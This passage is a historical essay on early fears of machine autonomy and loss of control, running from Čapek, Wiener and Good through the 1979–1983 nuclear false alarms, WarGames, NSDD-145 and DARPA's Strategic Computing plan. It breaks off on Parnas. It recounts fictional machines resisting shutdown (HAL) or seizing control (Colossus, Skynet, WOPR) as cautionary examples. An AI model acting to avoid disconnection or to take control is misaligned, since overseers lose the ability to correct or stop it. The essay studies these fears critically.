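# Early AI safety research and the fear of autonomous machines, from the 1980s to 2016

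## Fears of machine autonomy before 1980

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm that nobody intended. Most of the organisations that now do this work date from after 2000, but the worry behind it is much older. For most of the twentieth century, people met it far more often in novels, plays and films than in scientific journals. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) finds the same fear in *Frankenstein*, in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and in the work of the Victorian satirist Samuel Butler, and describes the central problem of today's research as a refinement of it. This resemblance does not show whether the stories caused any of the research, which is harder to establish.

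Machine autonomy here means a machine's capacity to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a machine whose actions matter to them. Either can occur without the other. An autopilot has considerable autonomy, but the pilot can switch it off. A payroll program has almost no autonomy, yet if ten thousand people depend on it and nobody understands it any longer, people may already have lost control of it.

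### Rebellion, literal obedience and the irrevocable handover

Talk of machines "taking over" usually runs three different fears together.

The oldest of these fears is that machines will rebel. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a factory makes artificial workers. One of its scientists alters some of them to be more like people. The robots develop hostile desires of their own, rise up, and kill everyone except a builder who still works with his hands.

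In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids fully follow their directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they never revolt. They forbid driving, sport and sharp tools because these can hurt someone. When people become unhappy under this care, the humanoids treat the unhappiness with drugs or brain surgery. The horror comes from literal obedience to a directive that the inventor wrote in good faith but that left out most of what people value.

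In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the American government irreversibly gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so that no one, including its designers, can tamper with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, demands a link to it, and launches missiles when the two governments cut the link. The fatal decision is the human one to give up control, which the government makes because a deterrent is less effective if a frightened president can switch it off.

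A story can involve more than one of these fears (Jones's computer, Colossus, soon forms its own plans), but the fears call for different remedies. A better-worded directive would have helped Williamson's characters but not Čapek's, and Jones's characters needed a way to switch the machine off.

HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew, and *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) calls it "malign". In the film, HAL turns on the two waking astronauts after it learns that they mean to disconnect it, and it cites the mission as its reason. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year traces the breakdown to conflicting orders to inform the crew truthfully and to hide the purpose of the voyage from them. On that account, HAL is closer to Williamson's humanoids than to a rebel. Unlike Colossus, HAL can be stopped, and the surviving astronaut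 reaches its memory modules and shuts it down.

Later writers on AI risk have often treated fiction as if it contained only Čapek's plot. The *Scientific American* article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* dismisses Hollywood's spontaneously evil machine as silly and argues that the real problem is a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. The criticism is fair to many films, but it overlooks Williamson, who published the same idea in a pulp magazine in 1947.

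### Turing and Wiener

The scientists who wrote about these dangers before 1980 acknowledged that they had read fiction too. Their common predecessor was Samuel Butler. Taylor and Dorin recount that he published a letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. He later worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon*.

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a BBC radio talk, was mostly about how to educate a machine, with a schoolmaster working two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. Turing turned to consequences only in the last lines. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage we should expect them to take control in the way the novel *Erewhon* describes.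 He gave no motive for this and no mechanism beyond superior ability. In another warning from 1951, which Wilks quotes, Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that the species would still feel greatly humbled. He was troubled there more by humanity's rank than by any particular harm.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described how people might lose control of a machine. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) opens by disputing the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that kept a record of past games and from time to time changed the weights it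 gave to factors such as mobility and pieces gained. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The program was modest evidence because, as Wiener conceded, its list of factors was rigid. But it supported his point, because the designer of such a program no longer follows many of the steps that lead to its moves.

Wiener argued that people may be able to understand any machine in principle and still understand it too late, because it works faster than they do. To stop it, they need a switch, but they also need to know in time that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He concluded that if people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, they must make certain beforehand that the goal they give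 it is "the purpose which we really desire".

A badly worded instruction to a slow machine is a nuisance that someone corrects. Disaster becomes likely when a machine follows its instructions literally and people lose control of it, as in both of Wiener's examples. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with stock he cannot sell before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. A learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons would have to train on war games, because there are not enough real nuclear wars to learn from. If the rules for winning those games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

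Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. He wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This analogy is the weakest part of the paper because Wiener does not explain why a machine would resent or outmanoeuvre anyone, and his argument about speed and purpose does not need it.

The stories Wiener cited in the paper are mostly about magic. They include the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie of the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after machinery kills his son. Wiener had already derived the danger they illustrate from feedback and from checkers, so the stories explain his choice of words better than they explain his conclusions. Those conclusions did not pass smoothly to later researchers.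 In *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk, was struck by how strongly Wiener's passages overlapped with the forum's own themes. This reaction suggests that the contributor had discovered a predecessor rather than been working from one.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) with the hopeful claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and an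 "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, *provided that* it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition does not guarantee the explosion he called unquestionable. A machine that can design a better one starts a runaway process only if the difficulty of further improvements does not grow faster than the designers' ability, and Good offered no argument on that point. His proviso also leaves the problem of control to the machine, although a machine that was not docile would be unlikely to provide the solution. Good did not say how to make a machine docile; most of the paper is a theory of how brains and machines might store meaning. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000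 million to the world, he valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that it could do harm instead of good. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Directly after the proviso about docility, Good wrote that it was curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Later quotations tend to drop these two sentences. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge cut them in *Technological Singularity* (1993), and Burden et al. end their extract just before them. Readers who know Good only through such extracts miss his acknowledgement that science fiction writers had made the point first.

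Good may also have influenced Jones. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined the first two such machines, one in America and one in Russia. He joked that they need not fight, because they would presumably meet by satellite and decide to connect themselves into a single machine, a possible route to world government. He guessed 1978 for the date and wanted the United Nations in charge. Four years later, Jones based the plot of *Colossus* on the same event. The novel came too late to be Good's source, but the dates do not show that Jones had read Good.

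### Weizenbaum and the meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, worried more about what people were already willing to hand over to machines than about what machines might become. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that some decisions call for human judgement and that computers ought not to make them, however well they perform. He also described large programs that institutions still relied on, although so many people had patched them over the years that nobody understood them. Handing decisions to such programs is irrevocable, because people cannot take a decision back once nobody can say what it was based on.

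In the book, Weizenbaum attacked AI researchers as an "artificial intelligentsia" who never questioned their effect on humanity, and histories of the field have tended to cast him as its lone dissenter. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archival papers to show that this picture is too simple. In June 1972, four years before the book, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, organised the meeting, and the Rockefeller Foundation hosted it. John McCarthy attended, although according to one published history he refused. Cordell Green, Daniel Bobrow, Peter Landin and John Alan Robinson also came, along with researchers from Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi. The only outsider on the panel was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director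 of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject. The villa's director remarked that the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

Michie first proposed the title "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time of the meeting, "responsibility" had become "implications", which moved the discussion from researchers' obligations to possible consequences. His preparatory papers included Good's 1965 speculations and a recent essay by Weizenbaum. Powell names no fiction among the papers, and she lists Wiener's 1960 paper as one of the missing works.

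The participants were specific about what could go wrong. Green's unpublished outline lists:

- loss of freedom as decisions pass from people to machines
- loss of control because nobody can understand complex systems
- urban control networks that disregard human values
- aids for "political megalomaniacs"
- persuasion and coercion in democracies
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence

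Michie gave out a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, asking when machines would approach adult human intelligence and whether the risk of an ultimate "take-over" was significant. The group suggested some state monitoring of access to large databases, but its other remedies were mostly more research, such as work on programs that could understand other programs. In its signed conclusion, the group acknowledged increasingly important social consequences, said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and made no commitments.

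McCarthy said that it was "too early to speculate", and Balfour and others had similar doubts. Powell calls the claim disingenuous for three reasons. First, the group spent its days speculating, with dates and scales. Second, McCarthy's patience was itself based on speculation that AI would one day let people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they could in 1972. Third, funding was at risk. James Lighthill was then completing a report for the British government that recommended moving funds away from building robots, and Michie knew that his own work would suffer. Michie's April 1971 plan for the conference had dealt only with threats, but the reports written afterwards balanced risks against benefits.

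The first two reasons are strong against McCarthy's words but weaker against what he may have meant, since a person can fill in a forecast and still think it premature to restrict research because of it. Powell concludes outright that the threat to funding helped motivate the claim and shaped the group's signed conclusion, though she leaves it to further research how far this held for each participant. Her evidence is circumstantial, resting mainly on the timing of the Lighthill report and the change in Michie's plans, and she writes only that the report *might* have influenced his priorities. Michie's later conduct also counts in his favour, since he tried to arrange a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. The researchers had identified the problem of control with some precision, but they set up nothing to continue the work.

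### AI around 1980

The machines of the time gave them little reason to hurry. The most promising programs were expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as several hundred or more if-then rules and applied them to a case. Stanford's MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections, and a program called R1 was starting to configure computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation. A doctor made the final decision about treatment, so MYCIN had hardly any autonomy in the sense defined above. But the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for much of American academic AI, and weapons were the one field in which a government had an obvious motive to let machines act faster than people could. Wiener thought in 1960 that simple, non-learning automata were probably already used in weapons.

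Between 1981 and 2016, films and novels about machines escaping control appeared alongside the first sustained professional work on the problem. Fiction may have prompted the research, in which case one would expect researchers or officials to have started after a particular story appeared and to name it as their reason. It may instead have only accompanied the research, as the story of the monkey's paw accompanied Wiener's argument about feedback. Or novelists and scientists may have been responding to the same events, as Jones and Wiener both did when they wrote about nuclear weapons under automatic command. There are examples from before 1980 of fiction accompanying research and of both responding to the same events. The only evidence from that period that fiction prompted research is Good's remark about taking science fiction seriously, and by his own references he had been working on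 the explosion argument since 1951.

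## WarGames and the first US computer security directive, 1983–1984

Between 1979 and 1983, computers in the American and Soviet warning systems gave several false alarms of nuclear attack. *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, is about such an alarm. President Reagan saw it the next day. The computer security directive that followed is the best-documented case of government action prompted by a film about a dangerous machine, though it dealt with only part of the danger in the film.

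### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet strike. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

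Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200. According to Robert Gates, then on the White House staff, Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when a third caller told him that other warning systems showed no launches. NORAD's officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. But Brzezinski, who had only the phone calls to go on, was convinced that the United States had to retaliate.

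The failure of June 1980 was smaller and took longer to end. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending other command posts messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At 2.25 a.m. a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller ordered crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

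*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the next half hour from the declassified record. NORAD reported at 2.28 that no sensor had detected anything, but at 2.39 the Pentagon's duty officer convened a conference of the command posts. At about that time a display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. A Senate report found that everyone involved was by then convinced that the data were wrong, yet at 2.49 the duty officer raised the conference to a higher level. This set off further procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended at 2.57. Three days later NORAD put its computers back into the faulty configuration to reproduce the error. The error recurred, and the Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to the bombers.

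*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, lists the repairs. NORAD acquired a separate test facility for $16 million, replaced the imitation warnings on its lines with ordinary test messages, and installed a display that showed its officers what their computers were sending out.

The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, nearly four months after the film opened, and the outside world did not learn of it until the 1990s. A satellite reported five American missiles because sunlight had reflected from the tops of clouds and the program that should have filtered out such reflections failed. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not pass it on as an attack. He thought that nobody would start a war with five missiles, ground radars showed nothing, and, as the broadcaster RFE/RL reports, he did not entirely trust the new system.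 He had good reason to distrust it, since it had entered service before it was fully ready. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining its programs.

It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, though he is famous for having done so. Russia's mission to the United Nations has said that no decision to launch could rest on a single source of data. The mission had an interest in saying so, but its claim is consistent with Soviet planning, which relied mainly on retaliating after an attack had landed.

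The computers in these cases could only inform people, not launch anything, and the danger was that people would believe them when they were wrong. After the 1980 alarms, Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told Carter that further false alerts were possible and that the country must keep its confidence in the human part of the system. The political scientist Scott Sagan has objected that the same errors could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, when officers would have been more inclined to believe them. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* adds that a person in the loop guarantees little if that person is working through a checklist, because the officers of June 1980 had sensor data that contradicted the display and still let the procedures run. People ended all the alarms correctly because they had a second source of information and, in Petrov's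 case, because he knew how the machine could go wrong.

### The plot of *WarGames* as a chain of failures

The film begins with two officers in a missile silo receiving an order to launch, unaware that it is a drill. One of them refuses to turn his key without speaking to someone first. Officials learn that 22 per cent of crews failed to launch during the drill. One official concludes that people are the unreliable part of the system and has the crews replaced with a computer called WOPR, which constantly simulates nuclear wars to learn how to win them.

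In *WarGames*, David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, has his computer dial telephone numbers in search of a games company. He reaches WOPR instead, finds a password that its designer left behind, and picks a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer puts a simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's live screens, as test software had done at the real NORAD in 1979. David disconnects, but WOPR keeps playing because it aims to win and nobody has ended the game. When he asks whether this is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is.

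The officers decide against a counterattack when bases shown as destroyed on their screens answer the telephone. WOPR then starts searching for the launch codes to finish the game itself. Nobody can switch it off, because the computers in the silos would register the shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and launch their missiles.

Each decision in this chain has a sensible motive. A deterrent that fails one time in five is a poor one, and a link that treats silence from headquarters as a sign of its destruction protects against a surprise attack there. But the first decision rests on seeing an officer's hesitation only as a defect, when a hesitating officer was also the last check on a mistaken order. The last decision leaves people no way to correct the mistake. WOPR is not malicious, and it is very close to the war-gaming machine that Wiener imagined in 1960.

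The film's analysis is weakest at the end. David and the designer get WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It applies the lesson to nuclear war and stops. The characters never regain control and are saved because the machine happens to draw the right conclusion, which is the kind of luck that Good's proviso about docility also required.

The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, consulted people who knew the systems. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls asking Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, whether an outsider could get into NORAD's computers. Ware replied that the claim that they were invulnerable was "a load of malarkey", because officers left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends. A young hacker,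 David Scott Lewis, gave the screenwriters the idea of dialling numbers until a computer answered.

The other half of the plot had support from General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, whom the writers met on a tour of the base. Lasker recalls that Hartinger liked the message about keeping people in the loop. Hartinger complained that the Defense Department was always pressing him to take them out to speed things up, and he mentioned that there had been false alarms. Lasker was recalling a conversation over drinks decades later, so his account does not establish what the department wanted. But it suggests that the handover in the film exaggerated a pressure its writers had heard about from a serving general.

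### Reagan's question and General Vessey's answer

Lasker's parents had often hosted the Reagans for dinner, and he arranged through Nancy Reagan to get the film to Camp David. The Reagans watched it there with a few staff on Saturday 4 June 1983. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was present, says the room was quiet afterwards until Mrs Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" He took her to mean a computer malfunction that nearly caused a nuclear disaster.

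The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting with members of Congress, Reagan retold the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey reported, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." His staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

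This account comes largely from one reporter, Fred Kaplan, who published it in his 2016 book *Dark Territory*. MEL Magazine prints excerpts from the book, and Rogoway credits Kaplan by name in *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*, so the many retellings do not independently confirm it. Weinberg supports the beginning of the story, since he saw the screening and knew that Reagan later raised the film with congressmen, but he does not confirm Vessey's answer.

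The exact wording of Reagan's question matters because the film depicts at least two dangers. Jerz, in *How Ronald Reagan’s Viewing of 1983 movie ‘WarGames’ affected US Cybersecurity*, reproduces a *New York Times* version that puts only "Could something like this really happen?" in quotation marks. The next sentence, on whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers, is unquoted and appears to be the reporter's gloss. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) attributes both sentences to Reagan. If the *Times* punctuation is right, Reagan asked about the whole plot, and the question narrowed to hacking as it passed through Vessey's office to Latham, who had an NSA background. Latham answered the part about intrusion, a subject he knew well.

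### NSDD-145

Kaplan writes that the question set off fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings, which ended when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 on 17 September 1984. The surviving papers fit this timing but do not confirm the cause. Neither an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), nor its CIA cover note, dated 7 September 1983, mentions the film. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and the group had first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The NSA had prepared the draft. Adding computers to the old policy greatly widened its scope, and the NSA's new role was controversial.

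In October 1983, GAO's *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983) also told Congress that the government needed a comprehensive policy, and a House subcommittee published its own recommendations in April 1984. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) later found the directive in line with the main thrust of those recommendations. Ware and the NSA had also understood the problem for years before Reagan heard of it, so the film explains his interest, and perhaps the directive's date, better than it explains the contents.

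The directive itself, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens with the threat. Computers and telecommunications were merging, and both were "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related forms of technical exploitation". Foreign nations already used the technology for this extensively, and terrorists and criminals could use it too. To meet the threat, the directive set up:

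- a steering group under the president's national security adviser
- an interagency committee to write operating policies
- an executive agent, the secretary of defense, to carry the policies out
- a national manager, the director of the NSA, to test government systems for weaknesses and approve security standards

It also told the government to encourage private companies to protect sensitive information.

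Every provision of NSDD-145 deals with threats from an adversary, and the directive defines security as protection against exploitation. Its released text does not mention nuclear launch, false warnings, faulty software or how much authority a machine should have. One passage remains secret, but it probably concerns foreign purchases of real estate, because an undated White House draft has a paragraph on that subject at the same point in the text. No intruder was involved in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so both could have happened even if the government had followed the directive perfectly. Repairs to the warning system proceeded separately, and in 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring.

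Lewis, the hacker who advised the screenwriters, says that the measures taken after Reagan saw the film put more people in the loop, but nothing in the directive supports this. Weinberg denies that any film changed Reagan's thinking about nuclear weapons, although he says that this one reinforced it. Officials could address the threat of hackers more easily than that of an autonomous machine, because the NSA already existed to deal with intruders and no American computer had launch authority that a directive could withdraw. The nearest real counterpart to WOPR was Perimeter, a Soviet system developed in the 1980s. It could launch a semi-automatic strike if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, though a few officers in a bunker still had to act. In the United States, computer scientists outside the government took up the question of computers in nuclear command.

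The directive's interagency committee, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, issued the guidance *NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87* in 1987, although MEL Magazine states that privacy concerns prevented the committee from ever forming. General William Odom, who signed the guidance, was the aide who had telephoned Brzezinski in 1979. Congress objected to giving a spy agency power over civilian computers. Jack Brooks, the congressman who had requested the audit of NORAD, wrote a law that took that power away, and a revised directive followed in July 1990. Congress also watched clips from *WarGames* while it debated the first federal laws against hacking, which led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Like the directive, the act dealt with computer security, meaning the protection of machines from people.

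### *The Terminator*

*The Terminator* opened on 26 October 1984, more than five weeks after Reagan signed NSDD-145, so it did not influence the directive. The film is mostly a chase, and a soldier from the future explains its computer, Skynet, in a few lines. He says that it was a defence network built for the Strategic Air Command and NORAD, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". It became intelligent, saw all people, not only the enemy, as a threat, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

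People hand authority to a machine in *The Terminator*, as they do in *WarGames*, but the film covers this in half a sentence and does not say who made the decision or why. It also does not explain why Skynet regards people as a threat. The explanation that Skynet struck back when its operators tried to shut it down comes from the 1991 sequel. Viewers of *WarGames* could name several decisions that somebody should have made differently, but the first *Terminator* gives an official or engineer almost nothing to correct.

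The accounts that trace policy to *WarGames* do not mention any policy or research document from the 1980s that cites *The Terminator*. This is only weak evidence that no such document exists, because the accounts are about a different film. New America mentions *The Terminator* only to point out that *WarGames* had shown an AI risking a third world war a year earlier. *The Terminator* became much more prominent in discussions of AI decades later, when newspapers began to illustrate articles about AI with its robots.

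## Computer scientists against military AI, 1983–1987

Less than five months after *WarGames* opened, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published a plan to give computers a much larger role in war. Some computer scientists objected, although DARPA had funded much of their field. They expected the machines to fail in situations nobody had foreseen, and officials to rely on them anyway. They were not worried that the machines would become too clever.

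### The Strategic Computing Program

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), dated 28 October, set out a programme that would cost about $600 million in its first five years. Military applications accounted for only about a sixth of the budget for the first three years. Most of the rest was for faster chips, new computer designs, and software that could see, understand speech and reason. But DARPA wanted the applications to "pull" this research along by setting it demanding problems, and it chose one for each service:

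- for the Army, an autonomous land vehicle that could plan a route, interpret what its sensors detected and act on it
- for the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" to help pilots who had more data coming in than they could absorb
- for the Navy, a battle management system that would forecast events for a carrier group, propose courses of action and explain its reasons

The pilot's associate and the battle management system would mainly advise people, but the vehicle would act by itself. DARPA imagined successors on land, at sea and in the air that would carry out attack missions with complete autonomy.

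DARPA's first argument for letting machines make decisions was that faster weapons with longer ranges had shortened the time for decisions, while the crews of aircraft, tanks and ships received more information than they could take in. It said existing computers could not solve this problem because they followed fixed rules and war was becoming less predictable. DARPA gave the example of a radar in a recent conflict. An enemy who owned the same radar sent in aircraft in groups of four, which split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept tracking near the point midway between them until it had lost all four. People in the field worked out what was wrong, but it took several days for programmers at home to write and test a correction and send it out by air.

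DARPA hoped that expert systems would shorten such delays, because users could change their rules quickly and see the reasoning behind their conclusions. Rules that are easy to edit would speed up a repair like the radar's, but the radar failed because its designers had not imagined the manoeuvre. The people writing an expert system's rules could overlook it just as easily.

The plan's most extreme example was defence against nuclear missiles, where DARPA thought it likely that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". It admitted that the factors affecting such decisions would be very complex and unpredictable, and that commanders worried about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war. DARPA wanted to overcome these difficulties by building better computers, but its critics thought the difficulties were reasons to keep computers out of the decision.

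Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, made bolder claims to Congress in early 1984. He testified that the future balance of military power could depend on using "superintelligent computers" to control advanced weapons, according to a trade newspaper article copied to an online discussion group in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84* (Newman, 1984). Cooper was partly selling the programme, which Congress would fund only if it had concrete objectives and milestones, as Salisbury (2020) recounts in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*. He thought a May 1983 draft contained too little about military uses, and DARPA rewrote it around the applications. The critics were therefore answering a document that DARPA had written partly to impress Congress, which was also the audience most likely to take its promises literally.

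### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

The critics had organised before this plan appeared. In 1981, computer scientists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto began discussing the danger of nuclear war over the company's email. Severo Ornstein, an engineer who had helped build the ARPANET, DARPA's computer network and a forerunner of the internet, was among those who started the discussion. In 1983 the group incorporated as Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Terry Winograd, a Stanford AI researcher who had turned critic, was a prominent early member. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* credits him with forming the group, but the discussions had begun at Xerox.

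The group's interest in unreliable computers also came before the plan. Members in Madison, Wisconsin, prepared a paper on computer unreliability and nuclear war for a symposium on the medical consequences of nuclear war on 15 October 1983, two weeks before the date on DARPA's document. Doctors had already organised against the arms race as professionals with relevant knowledge, and computer scientists could claim similar expertise in the machines that guided missiles and warned of attacks.

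### The argument of Ornstein, Smith and Suchman

Ornstein, Brian Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman wrote CPSR's best-known answer to DARPA. It appeared in February 1985 in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American society of computer scientists, and the magazine *Computers and People* reprinted it that spring. They objected to relying on AI for critical military decisions, though they accepted that it was an important technology and did not oppose military projects as such.

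They summarised DARPA's reasoning as follows. Faster battles force commanders to rely on computers, but existing computers cannot cope with uncertainty, so commanders fall back on people. People cannot cope with the speed and complexity either, so the country needs more powerful computers. The authors replied that the need for such computers did not make them possible. There might be no way for either machines or people to decide reliably under those conditions. Their argument that AI would not help has five steps:

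1. Any computer system, with or without AI, responds appropriately only to a limited range of situations. Missile warning systems had given false alarms because of a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a simulated attack.
2. People with judgement and common sense had kept these alarms from leading to a counterattack, and they had always had enough time to do so.
3. A computer that replaced those people would need common sense as well as expert knowledge.
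4. Common sense draws on a huge background of experience in ways that nobody can predict. When you give a friend directions to your house, you do not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre, because your friend will know. Since nobody can tell beforehand which piece of knowledge will matter, nobody can write all of it down as rules.
5. An event that the rules do not cover is therefore liable to set off a wrong reaction, and DARPA itself had described war as increasingly unpredictable.

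AI might even make matters worse, because people would trust it more than it deserved. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote that AI researchers tended to promise too much to win funding. When a program fell short of "reasoning" or "understanding", researchers tended to redefine the word to fit what the program did. Officials who took such words in their ordinary sense would then overestimate the machine.

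The authors' evidence that officials did so came from a Senate hearing on weapons in space in April 1984. Cooper and other officials acknowledged that a laser system might have to fire at Soviet missiles too soon after launch for the White House to decide, and that a computer might have to decide instead. Senator Joseph Biden, asking whether an error could provoke a real Soviet attack, began by supposing that the president made a mistake. Cooper interrupted, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

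The argument about common sense is strong against the technology of 1985, which consisted largely of rules that people had written by hand, but it does not show that a machine could never acquire background knowledge in some other way. The authors also read one passage of the plan too broadly, taking DARPA to mean that automatic systems would control strategic weapons. The passage concerns defence against incoming missiles, and none of the three planned applications was nuclear. Their point about time does not depend on either claim, because people cannot correct a system that has to act within seconds, however good or bad its common sense is.

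In July 1985 *Communications of the ACM* published a more favourable view by Mark Stefik, an AI researcher who also worked at Xerox. In *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, Stefik (1985) found the programme ambitious and perhaps too tightly scheduled, with some problems of definition, but "basically sound". This assessment of the research plan does not settle CPSR's objection, because a programme can be sound as research and still produce machines that nobody should trust with a decision about war.

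The programme's later record supports part of the critics' technical argument. Salisbury reports that DARPA spent more than $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, and that the original AI goals had disappeared by 1990. Expert systems and vision programs worked in the settings they were built for but could not be transferred to others. However, budget cuts from the end of 1985 also harmed the programme, and its work on speech and language reached both military and commercial use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of a history of the programme, concludes that calling the whole programme a failure would be misleading.

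### David Parnas and the software for missile defence

The computer system at issue in the Senate hearing belonged to a separate and much larger project, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In March 1983 President Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up SDI to find out how. Software would have to coordinate sensors and weapons, many of them in space, to track and destroy Soviet missiles in flight.

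The SDI office had asked David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, and eight other scientists to advise it on this software for $1,000 a day (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. He was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military because he held a security clearance and had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft.

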